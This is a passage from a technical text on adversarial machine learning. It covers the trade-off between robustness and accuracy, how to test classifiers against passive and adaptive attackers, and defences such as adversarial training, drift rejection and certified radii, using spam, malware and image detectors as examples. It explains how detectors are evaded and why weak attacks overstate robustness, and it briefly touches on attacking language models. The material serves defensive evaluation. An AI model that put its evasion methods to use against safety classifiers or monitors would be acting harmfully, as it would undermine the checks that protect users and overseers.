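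*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) divides the error rate under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for a permitted change to cause an error. The results of Crawford and colleagues for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, divide like this:

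| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Total under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.9% | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial | 12.2% | 26.2% | 38.4% |

Adversarial training removed most of the boundary error but doubled the natural error. In a classifier that detects malicious inputs, a similar result would help against attackers who craft their inputs but give more opportunities to those who submit unaltered ones. Ford and colleagues see no conflict between this result and their own findings, because adversarial training can increase errors on clean images while reducing them on noisy ones.

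Critics reply that the simple setting may not resemble real tasks. People could still read the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues had altered, so digits have features that are both reliable and hard to change. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier arguments that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if its output changes slowly enough around each input. On this view, current methods lose accuracy because they fail to find such a classifier.

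Extra data might help developers make a classifier robust without losing accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which the developer trains a standard model, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on both the original and the newly labelled data. An email provider has plenty of unlabelled mail, but the standard model's mistakes would become wrong labels. More data may not be enough, since some studies that Heinrich and colleagues review found the loss of accuracy particularly where data was plentiful. In 2025, *PRBench* still found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images.

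It is harder to say whether malware classifiers can avoid the trade-off. Malware has to do its harm, so its author can't change every feature. But the Windows Defender updates described earlier behaved so much like malware that the behaviour an author can't change may not be enough to tell them apart.

### Adversarial training under natural shift

Distribution shift usually changes more about an input than a little random noise does. Ford and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial training improved average accuracy and helped most with blurring. But under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the standard network. Training on noise also reduced accuracy under severe fog and loss of contrast.

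*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues that resistance to small crafted changes guarantees some resistance to random noise, but that the guarantee covers a natural change only if it is small by the measure used in training. Fog changes much of an image at once, so the change can be large by that measure even though a person still recognizes the scene.

Recent evidence is mixed. Heinrich and colleagues trained networks on recordings of individual birds and tested them on recordings from unattended microphones, which pick up several species and much more background noise. These differences came from equipment and surroundings, and nobody was trying to avoid detection. Adversarial training raised average precision on the unaltered test recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms (for example, from 0.300 to about 0.332), and it also made the networks harder to attack.

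Other comparisons are less favourable. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between natural and adversarial robustness among models of the same design. Pre-training on more data, or on unlabelled data, significantly improved natural robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes training on realistic variations produced by a generative model. This improved accuracy in difficult natural conditions by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points over leading adversarially robust classifiers. The method needs examples of the expected variation, which a defender may not have in advance.

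*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) helps explain why the results differ. It analyses a linear classifier with two features. The core feature always indicates the correct label, while the spurious feature usually does so in training but not in use. In a malware detector, the core feature might be password theft, and the spurious feature a file name that occurs only in the sandbox.

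Wang and colleagues found that training on crafted inputs made a classifier rely more on a spurious feature if that feature separated the classes more clearly than the core feature did. Accuracy then fell when the data distribution shifted. If the core feature was clearer, the classifier relied more on that instead, even when the two features nearly always agreed in training. When they agreed less often, training with limited changes to each feature helped under a wider range of conditions. The experiments used only synthetic data, but they suggest that adversarial training will not reliably correct a malware detector that has learned to rely on features specific to its sandbox.

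Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested other existing remedies for natural shift on several real shifts, and none improved results on all of them. Some helped consistently with changes in texture, but not with changes such as geographic location.

### Which improvements carry over

A new feature helps against both kinds of attack if the attacker can't change it. In the 100-feature example, the filter catches 37% of unaltered malicious inputs and 9% of crafted ones. If a new feature raises the mean malicious score from 2 to 3 without affecting the benign scores or the spread, the filter catches 75% of unaltered malicious inputs and 37% of crafted ones. But if the attacker can remove the new feature and still make all the other changes, the filter catches only 9% of crafted inputs, although an ordinary test on unaltered inputs would show the improvement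 to 75%.

Removing a misleading feature can also reduce both ordinary and crafted errors. For example, a malware author who learned that a detector relied on the file name "SogouExp" could presumably avoid that name. By contrast, a spam filter that ignored the word "Tuesday" would stop one crafted attack but make more ordinary errors.

Retraining on recent inputs corrects for drift but doesn't necessarily make attacks harder. *REPLICANT* measured the effects of both drift and attacks on Android malware detectors. Adversarially trained detectors still lost performance as malware changed. Active learning, in which the defender labels selected new samples and retrains on them, recovered that performance but made the detectors easier to attack again. A modified version of active learning recovered the performance while preserving the robustness from adversarial training.

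Protection against crafted inputs can also depend on older data. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that existing defences assume a fixed distribution, so robustness learned from old, labelled malware may not extend to newer samples. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) found that robustness did carry over to kinds of images absent from training, but nobody was changing those images in response to the classifier. Malware authors can change their malware in response, and in *REPLICANT* adversarial training became less protective as attackers gained modifications absent from the defender's training.

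## What each kind of attacker requires of a test

A change to a classifier can improve its performance on crafted inputs and worsen it on unaltered ones, so a defender has to measure the two separately. A test for passive attackers estimates how often, on average, the classifier misses unaltered malicious inputs, while a test for active attackers searches for the worst input they could send.

Average performance can be a very poor guide to worst-case performance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

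### Sampling for passive attackers

The test sample has to come from the distribution that the classifier will meet in use. Biggio and colleagues point out that standard methods such as cross-validation assume this. Cross-validation repeatedly splits one collection into training and test sets, so the two sets resemble each other even if neither resembles the mail that the classifier will later receive.

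A split by time is closer to real use. For an experiment on spam, Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails of a public collection in order of arrival, trained their filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the rest. The gap in time between training and test data should match how often the defender retrains. For example, a provider that retrains its filter every week should test it on the following week's mail.

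A split by source puts everything from one spam campaign, malware family or image generator in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of training inputs. Whether this split is right depends on what the defender wants to know. The retrained image detectors in *AIGI-26* had seen images from all 26 generators, so the test is fair if people will keep using those generators. To learn about new generators, the defender would have to hold out each generator in turn and average the results. The sample size is then 26, however many images each generator supplies.

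The way the defender finds malicious inputs also matters. If a provider builds its test set from messages that its own filter blocked, the set can't contain any spam that the filter missed. User reports help, but they leave out whatever users don't notice. It is better to have people check a random sample of accepted messages, although this takes a lot of work when spam is rare among them.

The sample should also come from the inputs that reach the classifier in deployment, after any earlier defences. Suppose a blocklist of known senders stops 900 of every 1,000 spam messages before they reach a filter. The filter would have caught 99% of those 900, but it catches 60% of the other 100. A test on all 1,000 messages gives the filter a TPR of 95%, though its TPR on the mail it actually receives is 60%. The blocklist and filter together catch 96%. A provider needs the 96% to know how much spam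 reaches inboxes, and the 60% to decide whether the filter needs work. Kaya and colleagues' malware detectors did worse on customers' computers partly because earlier defences had removed the easy cases.

### Measuring at a low false-positive rate

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector. If half the inputs are malicious, an accuracy of 60% could mean a true-positive rate (TPR) of 20% with no false positives, which might be useful, or a TPR of 100% with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 80%, which would not be. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%. Biggio and colleagues measured the area under the curve of TPR against FPR only up to an FPR of 10%, because blocking legitimate mail does much more harm than letting spam through.

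A test at a low FPR needs many benign inputs as well as malicious ones. If a threshold flags 10 of 1,000 benign inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its FPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the example with two normal curves, the best detector's TPR is 28% at the lower of these FPRs and 46% at the higher. The defender's estimate of the TPR at an FPR of 1% could therefore be off by about nine percentage points in either direction, even with unlimited malicious inputs. If the threshold flags 1,000 of 100,000 benign inputs, the interval narrows to between 0.94% and 1.06%.

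### What 300 samples without a miss can support

Suppose a classifier catches all of 300 malicious inputs. Its true miss rate, p, may still be above zero. If the inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

A classifier with a miss rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a miss. For larger samples the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of inputs, so supporting a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without a miss. With 300 inputs, one miss raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%.

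These limits assume that the messages are independent. If the 300 messages are 30 variants from each of 10 spam campaigns, and the filter always treats variants of the same campaign alike, the sample is equivalent to 10 independent messages and the limit is 26%.

The limit also applies only to the average over the distribution that supplied the sample, not to each kind of input within it. Suppose one spam message in 200 advertises a certain product, and the filter misses all of these messages but catches all other spam. A sample of 300 spam messages has a 22% chance of containing none of them. The filter's average miss rate is only 0.5%, but the spammers who sell that product get through every time.

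### The usual measure of robustness

To test a classifier against active attackers, the tester needs a threat model, including an action space, and then searches that space for inputs that cause errors. Gilmer and colleagues give the measure that most research on small changes uses. For each test input x with the correct label y, the tester looks for the worst permitted change, δ, and then calculates:

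error under attack = the average, over test inputs, of [1 if f(x + δ) ≠ y, otherwise 0]

Here f(x + δ) is the classifier's label for the changed input. For this measure, the tester looks for the worst change to each starting point, then averages the results over starting points drawn at random from the test set. Carlini and colleagues describe another common measure, the size of the smallest change that causes an error, also averaged over starting points.

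Many real attackers can choose which malicious input to alter. Suppose only 5% of mortgage offers have a permitted change that gets them past a filter, so the filter's error under attack is 5%. A spammer who can write 40 different offers still has an 87% chance of having at least one that can be altered to get through, if the offers are independent.

An attacker can also send the starting points unaltered, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because each misclassified some inputs in its test set. Many of the defences made the attack easier by increasing the number of these errors.

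Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about how to weigh the two kinds of error. He thought a test should approximate the conditions of use, including how often an attacker is present. In one of the paper's examples, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. By the same calculation, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that Crawford and colleagues measured makes fewer errors overall than the standard one if more than about 9% of inputs are crafted. But this share isn't fixed, because attackers are more likely to craft inputs against a classifier if crafting works.

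### Why a failed attack proves little

A tester can rarely be certain of having found the worst change. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 inputs, the classifier is vulnerable on at least those 30, but a better attack might succeed on more. The measured error under attack is therefore a lower limit on the true error. Testing 1,000 inputs reduces the sampling error to at most about three percentage points, but it doesn't make the attack better at finding changes that work. To show that no permitted change works, the tester needs a formal guarantee.

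Combining attacks gives a less optimistic estimate of robustness. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 inputs, with only 10 in common. Each attack alone suggests a robustness of 70%, but an attacker who tried both would succeed on 50 inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it, instead of reporting the average result of the best single attack.

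Spam filters that add up word weights are an exception, because a tester can calculate the worst case exactly. In the experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker could add or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each spam message. The attacker lowers the score as much as possible by ranking the words by the size of their weights and going down the list, adding words with negative weights and disguising those with positive ones, until the limit is reached. Biggio and colleagues changed the list of words the filter receives, not the emails themselves, so some of these changes might have spoiled the advertisement.

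They repeated the attack with increasing limits and plotted the filters' performance against the number of words. They compared eight filters, which used two learning methods and between 1,000 and 20,000 words. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. The attack got every spam message past every filter once the limit reached 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter.

A curve like this is more useful than a single figure because the tester rarely knows how much a real attacker can change. For the filter with 100 features, the TPR at an FPR of 1% falls from 37% to 20% if the attacker can lower every feature by 0.05, to 9% at 0.1, and to 1% at 0.2. A defender who reported only the result for 0.05 would make the filter look much safer than one who reported only the result for 0.2.

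The curve also helps reveal a faulty attack. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack's success rate should rise with the limit and eventually reach 100%, since an attacker who may change an image completely can always cause an error. If the curve levels off below 100%, the attack has probably stopped working. This check is less conclusive for malware, because the detector may catch every altered version that still functions as malware.

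### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner's study shows how much a test result can depend on the attack. They examined ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting crafted images. Their test images were handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- **Zero knowledge:** The attacker crafts images to fool the image classifier and doesn't know that there is a detector.
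- **Limited knowledge:** The attacker knows how the detector works and how its developers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data. The attacker can train a surrogate on similar data.
- **Perfect knowledge:** The attacker has the detector's parameters too.

Six of the detectors did much worse than expected even against attackers with zero knowledge, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than many of the developers had tried. One detector had caught 99% of images from two simpler attacks, including Goodfellow's single-step attack. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered ones.

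They then gave the attacker perfect knowledge and fitted the attack to each detector. The attack now searched for a small change that made the image classifier mislabel the image and the detector accept it. All ten detectors failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple images. The table shows three of the detectors on handwritten digits, where the attacks on the unprotected classifier needed an average change of 2.05.

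| How the detector works | Share of attacks caught, attacker unaware of it | Success of the fitted attack | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image classifier has an extra class for crafted images | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| A separate network looks for crafted images | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| The image classifier runs many times with random parts switched off, and the detector flags images whose results vary | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

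The detector with random parts still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first fitted attack. A tester who had stopped there would have concluded that the detector worked fairly well. Carlini and Wagner worked out that the quantity they were optimizing varied too widely for the search to make progress. They replaced it with one that averaged over many random versions of the network, and the new attack succeeded on 98% of images. The detector did make attacks harder, and they considered it the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken. On photographs, an attack had to make a change about five times as large, but people still couldn't see it.

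Attackers with limited knowledge often succeeded too. Against the detector with an extra class, attacks built on a surrogate model succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed without the detector.

Another detector relied on the border pixels in images of handwritten digits, which are almost always black and which ordinary attacks had changed slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On photographs, which have no such border, the detector found no difference between natural and crafted images.

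Researchers disagree about whether the zero-knowledge test is worth doing. Carlini and colleagues call it a bare minimum and see no justification for studying an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. They report that Carlini and Wagner regret not making clear that they included this attacker only to show how weak some detectors were. Gilmer and colleagues warn against neglecting simple attacks that are likely to happen. Many phishers, for example, probably know nothing about a particular detector. A zero-knowledge test can reasonably estimate how well a detector will do against them for now, but it can't show what will happen once they notice the detector and respond.

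### Hardness inversion and other warning signs

An attacker with more knowledge or freedom can always do what a weaker attacker does, so a test in which the stronger attacker succeeds less often must be flawed. Gilmer and colleagues call this result hardness inversion. For example, if attackers who can only send queries succeed on 55% of inputs, attackers with full access must be able to succeed on at least 55%. If a tester reports 40% for full access, the tester's attack failed to use that access properly.

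A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the errors. Suppose a filter rounds its score to "spam" or "legitimate" before anyone can see it. A tiny change to the message usually has no effect on the rounded score, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. An attack that works on a surrogate or sends many queries may still succeed.

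Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that would reveal such problems:

- Attacks that use gradients should succeed more often than attacks that don't, and there should be very few individual inputs where only the latter succeed.
- Attacks with full access should do better than attacks transferred from a surrogate, and better than 10,000 or more random changes of the same size.
- Many small steps should work better than a single step.
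- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack hadn't finished searching.

Passing all of these checks doesn't establish that a classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would probably satisfy the whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences they knew of failed parts of it.

### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular response to the advice of Carlini and colleagues. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with one that doesn't use gradients, and it automatically checks whether they have finished searching. Its fixed settings make results easier to compare. But Carlini and colleagues had warned against relying on existing attacks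 with default settings, because designers had tuned those attacks to earlier defences. AutoAttack is therefore a good starting point, but a tester still has to fit an attack to the defence, as Carlini and Wagner did.

Flawed attack software can also make a test unreliable. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many tests are unreliable because researchers use unverified code, compare attacks on different models or give some attacks more computing time than others. They built AttackBench, which runs gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks the available versions to help testers choose a good one. A high rank on existing models doesn't guarantee that an attack will work well against a new kind of defence.

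Testers also need to be more exact about what the attacker knows. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, divide this knowledge into information about the model, its data, its training and its defences. They found that attackers without access to the model could make up for much of that lack with information about the training data or process. A tester who says only that the attacker has no access to the model therefore leaves out facts that could change the result. Testers can sometimes reasonably assume that the attacker lacks a small secret, such as the key in Google's version of Magika. Carlini and colleagues accept this assumption if the defender can easily replace the secret and attackers can't extract it through queries.

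Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that making models resist small changes to images is still a largely unsolved problem after a decade, and that many tests still lack rigour. Language models are even harder to test, because human experts find more effective attacks than automatic searches do. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack, but think this mostly reflects better average behaviour, with little improvement in the worst case. They recommend that researchers state whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to understand how models fail. For work on how models fail, they prefer narrow, exactly defined problems, because the results can be compared fairly.

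### Why replaying stored attacks is a passive test

Defenders often save the attacks that beat an old classifier and test its replacement on them. The attackers crafted these inputs for the old classifier, so the inputs are a static test set for the new one. The result is an average over a fixed distribution, as in any test for passive attackers.

Suppose the defender replaces the filter's 100 features with 100 different ones that are equally informative and independent of the old ones. The saved attacks lowered every old feature by 0.1 and left the new ones unchanged. The old filter caught 9% of these attacks, and the new filter catches 37%, the same share as for unaltered inputs. An attacker who recalculates the changes for the new features brings the new filter's TPR back down to 9%, so testing it only on the saved attacks makes it seem four times as good under attack as the old one.

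Testing a new filter on saved attacks is informative if the filter misses them, because attackers can then keep using them without further effort. If the filter catches them, the defender learns only that those attacks, and others from the same source, no longer work. This is still worth knowing, because attackers share and reuse attacks that work. Tests that use fixed collections of attacks on language models have the same limit.

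A defender can learn more by saving the program that produced the attacks and rerunning it on the new classifier. The program then adapts its inputs to that classifier but doesn't change its method of attack. Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, because the defence may have adapted to that one method.

Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) tested the detector in *RAID: Randomized Adversarial-Input Detection for Neural Networks* (unrelated to the 2025 collection of altered images called *RAID*) with six well-known attacks on the image classifier, none of which took the detector into account. An attack that does so is hard to obtain for a new detector because, as they note, no ready-made attack adapts to every detector and each one needs its own. To resist such attacks, they proposed choosing at random from a pool of detectors for each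 image, and argued that fitting an attack to the whole pool would be infeasible. They may be right, but the claim needs to be tested, because Carlini and Wagner got past a random detector by averaging over its random versions.

### Tests for blind changes and selection attacks

A test for blind changes is a passive test with one extra step. The tester takes a fresh sample of malicious inputs, alters them by the procedure that attackers use, such as adding 100 random dictionary words, and measures the average miss rate. When calculating a confidence interval, the tester should count all altered copies of one message as a single message. If attackers can send several versions of a message, the tester should also report how often at least one gets through.

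A classifier trained on one kind of blind change may fail on another. Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving whole families of changes out of training and using them only in the test. For example, a developer might train an image detector on cropped and blurred pictures and test it on pictures with lines drawn across them. Gilmer and colleagues think such a test is limited but more reliable than searching for the worst case, which researchers have often got wrong.

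For a selection attack, the tester needs a realistic pool of unaltered inputs, the feedback an attacker would get and a limit on the number of tries. The limit can be much lower for a social network that bans users after one forbidden upload than for an email provider that lets anyone open new accounts. The tester then measures how many simulated attackers find at least one input that gets through, and how long they can keep reusing it. Each simulated attacker should have a separate pool, because an average miss rate doesn't show differences between attackers.

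Strong claims about selection attacks require very large test samples. Suppose a defender wants to show that an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier's miss rate would have to be below about 0.005%. To show this with 95% confidence, the defender would have to test about 58,000 independent malicious inputs with no misses.

| Test | Claim it can support | Where the claim stops |
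|---|---|---|
| Fresh, unaltered inputs from the classifier's real place in the system | Average miss rate for passive attackers, at a stated FPR and with a confidence interval | When the distribution shifts |
| Unaltered inputs from a later period or a new source | Average miss rate after that kind of shift | At other kinds of shift |
| Inputs with blind changes | Average miss rate for that way of altering inputs | At other ways of altering them |
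| Simulated selection attacks | Chance that an attacker with a given pool and number of tries gets something through | At larger pools or more tries |
| Stored crafted attacks | Whether those attacks, or others from the same source, still work | At attacks made for the new classifier |
| Standard attacks run again on the new classifier | The classifier is at least this vulnerable | At attacks fitted to the defence |
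| Attacks fitted to the defence, with stated knowledge and limits | The classifier is at least this vulnerable. If skilled testers fail, this is some evidence of robustness | At better attacks, or attackers with more knowledge or freedom |

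## What each kind of attacker requires of a defence

To stop passive attackers, a defender has to lower the classifier's average miss rate on malicious inputs that aren't adapted to it. Active attackers search for errors to exploit, so the defender has to leave few errors within their reach or make those errors too hard to find. Some measures work against both kinds of attacker, but many standard remedies for ordinary errors work only if nobody is studying the classifier.

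### Repairing ordinary errors

The obvious remedies for ordinary errors are training data that resembles the inputs the classifier receives in use, regular retraining, and better features. Kaya and colleagues changed how they trained their malware detectors and gained only a few percentage points. The table shows how much each change contributed to the TPR of their best type of model on customers' computers, at an FPR of 1%.

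| Change to the training | Trained on sandbox traces | Trained on customers' traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| Equal numbers of programs from every malware family | 15.9% | Not tried |
| Families in the proportions found on customers' computers | 20.0% | Not tried |
| Softer labels for doubtful programs | Not tried | 50.6% |
| The better change above, plus a penalty for inconsistency | 21.6% | 51.8% |

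The softer labels rose gradually with the number of antivirus engines that flagged a program, reaching 1 at 20 engines. A program that six engines flagged got a label of 0.41, whereas the ordinary rule would have labelled it malware outright. The inconsistency penalty applied when the model represented two traces of the same program differently.

The rise from 49.5% to 51.8% amounts to only about nine malware samples in the test set. Giving every family equal weight made the models worse, probably because there were more than 600 families and many were tiny or mislabelled.

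Switching from sandbox traces to customers' traces helped much more than any of these methods. It raised the TPR to almost 50%, whereas adding traces from a second sandbox raised it only to 17.5%. Variety among the customers' traces also helped. The TPR rose from 43.0% with one trace per program to 49.5% with four, but using sixteen added almost nothing. A defender with very few customers' traces could do 3 to 5 percentage points better by taking a model trained on sandbox traces and training it further on them.

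Retraining corrects a shift only after the defender has collected and labelled some of the new inputs. Labels for new malware can take about a year to settle because antivirus companies revise them, but waiting that long would leave the model badly out of date. Early labels seem good enough, since 98% of those in the sandbox training set agreed with the labels from years later.

Retraining gives active attackers another way to attack, because they supply some of the new training data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, recommends adding a cryptographic signature to each input and its label as soon as someone labels it. Later tampering would invalidate the signature, and the defender could restore an earlier version of the data. A signature can't help if the attacker sent a misleading input before it was labelled, as a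 spammer can do just by sending mail.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can abstain on some inputs. A drift detector measures how much an input differs from the training data, and the defender can send the most unusual inputs to human reviewers or a slower analysis.

Kaya and colleagues added a drift detector to a sandbox-trained model and set it to reject 15% of ordinary sandbox traces. On customers' computers, the detector rejected 68% of malicious traces and 46% of benign ones. Among the traces the detector accepted, the model's TPR rose from about 17% to 26%. Out of 100 malicious traces, the system would set aside 68, catch 8 and miss 24. If the defender blocked every rejected trace, the TPR would be about 76%, but the FPR would be at least 46%.

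Rejection had worked better in earlier research on drift. Here the benign programs had shifted too, so being unusual was only weak evidence of being malicious.

Human review is practical only if the detector rejects few inputs. A provider that handles a million emails a day and sets aside 1% of them has 10,000 to review. At a minute each, that is about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people working full time. The phishing detector described earlier kept review practical because it was uncertain about only a small share of pages. An attacker could also use up the reviewers' time by sending many strange but harmless inputs.

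### Attackers who imitate normal inputs

A detector of unusual inputs works if malicious inputs stand out. Passive attackers don't try to disguise their inputs, but active attackers can try to craft inputs that both receive a lower malicious score from the classifier and look normal to the detector.

In the filter with 100 features, these two aims coincide. Lowering every feature by 0.1 also brings the malicious inputs closer to typical benign ones, so a detector that measures that distance would be less likely to reject them.

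In his dissertation, Kaya developed an attack that crafts abnormal inputs to be statistically similar to normal ones. It evaded a range of published detectors that had worked against conventional crafted examples, which were designed only to fool the classifier. Kaya concludes that the detectors' earlier success gave a false sense of security.

Drift detection can still be useful against passive attackers, and against active attackers who don't know about it. But a defender who sees no unusual inputs can't conclude that nobody is attacking.

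### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training process. The developer looks for the parameters θ that solve:

minimize, over θ, the average over training inputs of [the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

This is called a min-max problem. The inner part is the attacker's problem from earlier, and the outer part is ordinary training on the altered inputs. In practice, the developer alters each batch of inputs with a gradient attack on the current model before training on it, so the altered inputs change as the model does, unlike stored attacks.

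The developer can only approximate the inner maximum. If the attack used in training is weak, the model may learn to resist that attack and little else. A stronger attack slows training. An attack that takes ten gradient steps for each ordinary training step requires about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Raff and colleagues give a much higher estimate, 100 to over 1,000 times, and point out that a developer who retrains every quarter must repeat that computation each time. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

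Adversarial training gives the developer valuable but limited protection. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues measured was far more robust than the standard one, but its accuracy under attack was only 61.6%.

Detectors of synthetic images often have no such protection. Shahjahan and colleagues tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on images from an earlier study, in which an image generator was adjusted until its output fooled surrogate detectors. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 81.9%. One detector, FIRE, had been 100% accurate on a standard dataset and fell to 50% under attack.

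Shahjahan and colleagues doubt that adversarial training would solve this for long, because an attacker can train a surrogate in the same way and craft new images against it. They instead changed the features, partly by adding kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation in a signal comes from rare extreme values. They thought existing attacks would leave kurtosis mostly unchanged. The changes raised the best detector's accuracy under attack from 81.9% to 97.15%. However, the test used existing attack images, so the result covers only stored attacks. An attacker who knew about the new features could build them into a surrogate too, so the same objection would apply to this defence.

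### Guarantees within a radius

Adversarial training can't establish that no successful attack remains. A defender who needs that guarantee must prove that no change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer.

Such proofs often use a limit on how quickly the classifier's scores can change, called a Lipschitz constant. An input's margin is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. If the margin can fall by at most K per unit of change to the input, then an input with margin m keeps its label under every change shorter than m/K. For example, if the margin is 0.6 and K = 2, no change shorter than 0.3 can alter the label.

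K is easy to find for a filter that adds up weighted features, because it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. In the 100-feature example every weight is 0.1, so K is 0.1 × √100 = 1. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. If a malicious input scores 0.5 above the threshold, no change shorter than 0.5 can get it through. Lowering every feature by 0.1 is a change of length 1 and lowers the score by 1, which is enough.

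Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that the limits researchers can calculate for ordinary neural networks are too loose to be useful. A developer can design a network with a small K, but this reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

The other common method is randomized smoothing. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and takes the majority answer. If there are two classes and a share p of noisy copies get the winning label, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, this limit is 0.58. The formula is the same as the earlier one for a flat boundary, but for the majority vote it holds whatever the shape of the original classifier's boundary. Estimating p takes hundreds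 or thousands of classifier runs per input.

A guarantee of this kind applies only to changes smaller than the radius, so it doesn't cover cropping a picture or rewriting a spam message. It also doesn't hinder passive attackers, because it guarantees only that the label won't change, not that the label is right. If the classifier mistakes an unaltered malicious input for a benign one, the defender may end up with a proof that small changes won't correct the mistake.

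### Detecting crafted inputs

Zhang and colleagues aim to reject every crafted input within the radius instead of classifying it correctly. Suppose again that an image has a margin of 0.6 and K = 2, and the attacker can make a change of length 0.5. The attacker needs 0.3 of that to reach the boundary, and the remaining 0.2 can build a margin of at most 0.4 on the other side. In general, an attacker who changes the label ends up with a margin of at most Kε − m.

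The defender doesn't know the original margin m, but m can't be negative, so rejecting every image with a margin below Kε (1 in this example) catches every crafted image within the radius. It also rejects every clean image with a margin that small.

Zhang and colleagues tested a network whose K they knew exactly. Their rule caught every crafted CIFAR-10 image at a radius of 0.3 but also rejected 31.5% of clean images. A rule that used the network's own guaranteed radius rejected 59.0% of clean images. The two rules should be equivalent, since a margin below Kε means a guaranteed radius below ε. The difference probably comes from how each method calculates the radius.

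For ordinary networks, the simpler of their two practical detectors estimates K near each input. It runs its own gradient attack on the input, with up to ten steps and a total change of no more than ε, and compares the margins before and after. Algebraically, this test amounts to checking whether the attack changed the label, and the detector rejects the input if it did. It does so because an attacker who crossed the boundary with a change of length ε or less could cross back by reversing that change. The table shows the detector's results on two ordinary networks.

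| Images | Radius ε | Crafted images caught | Clean images rejected | Crafted images both caught and covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.3% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 54.8% | 41.9% |

These radii are small. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about 2 levels out of 255. The detector had to reject almost every clean image to catch attacks of that size.

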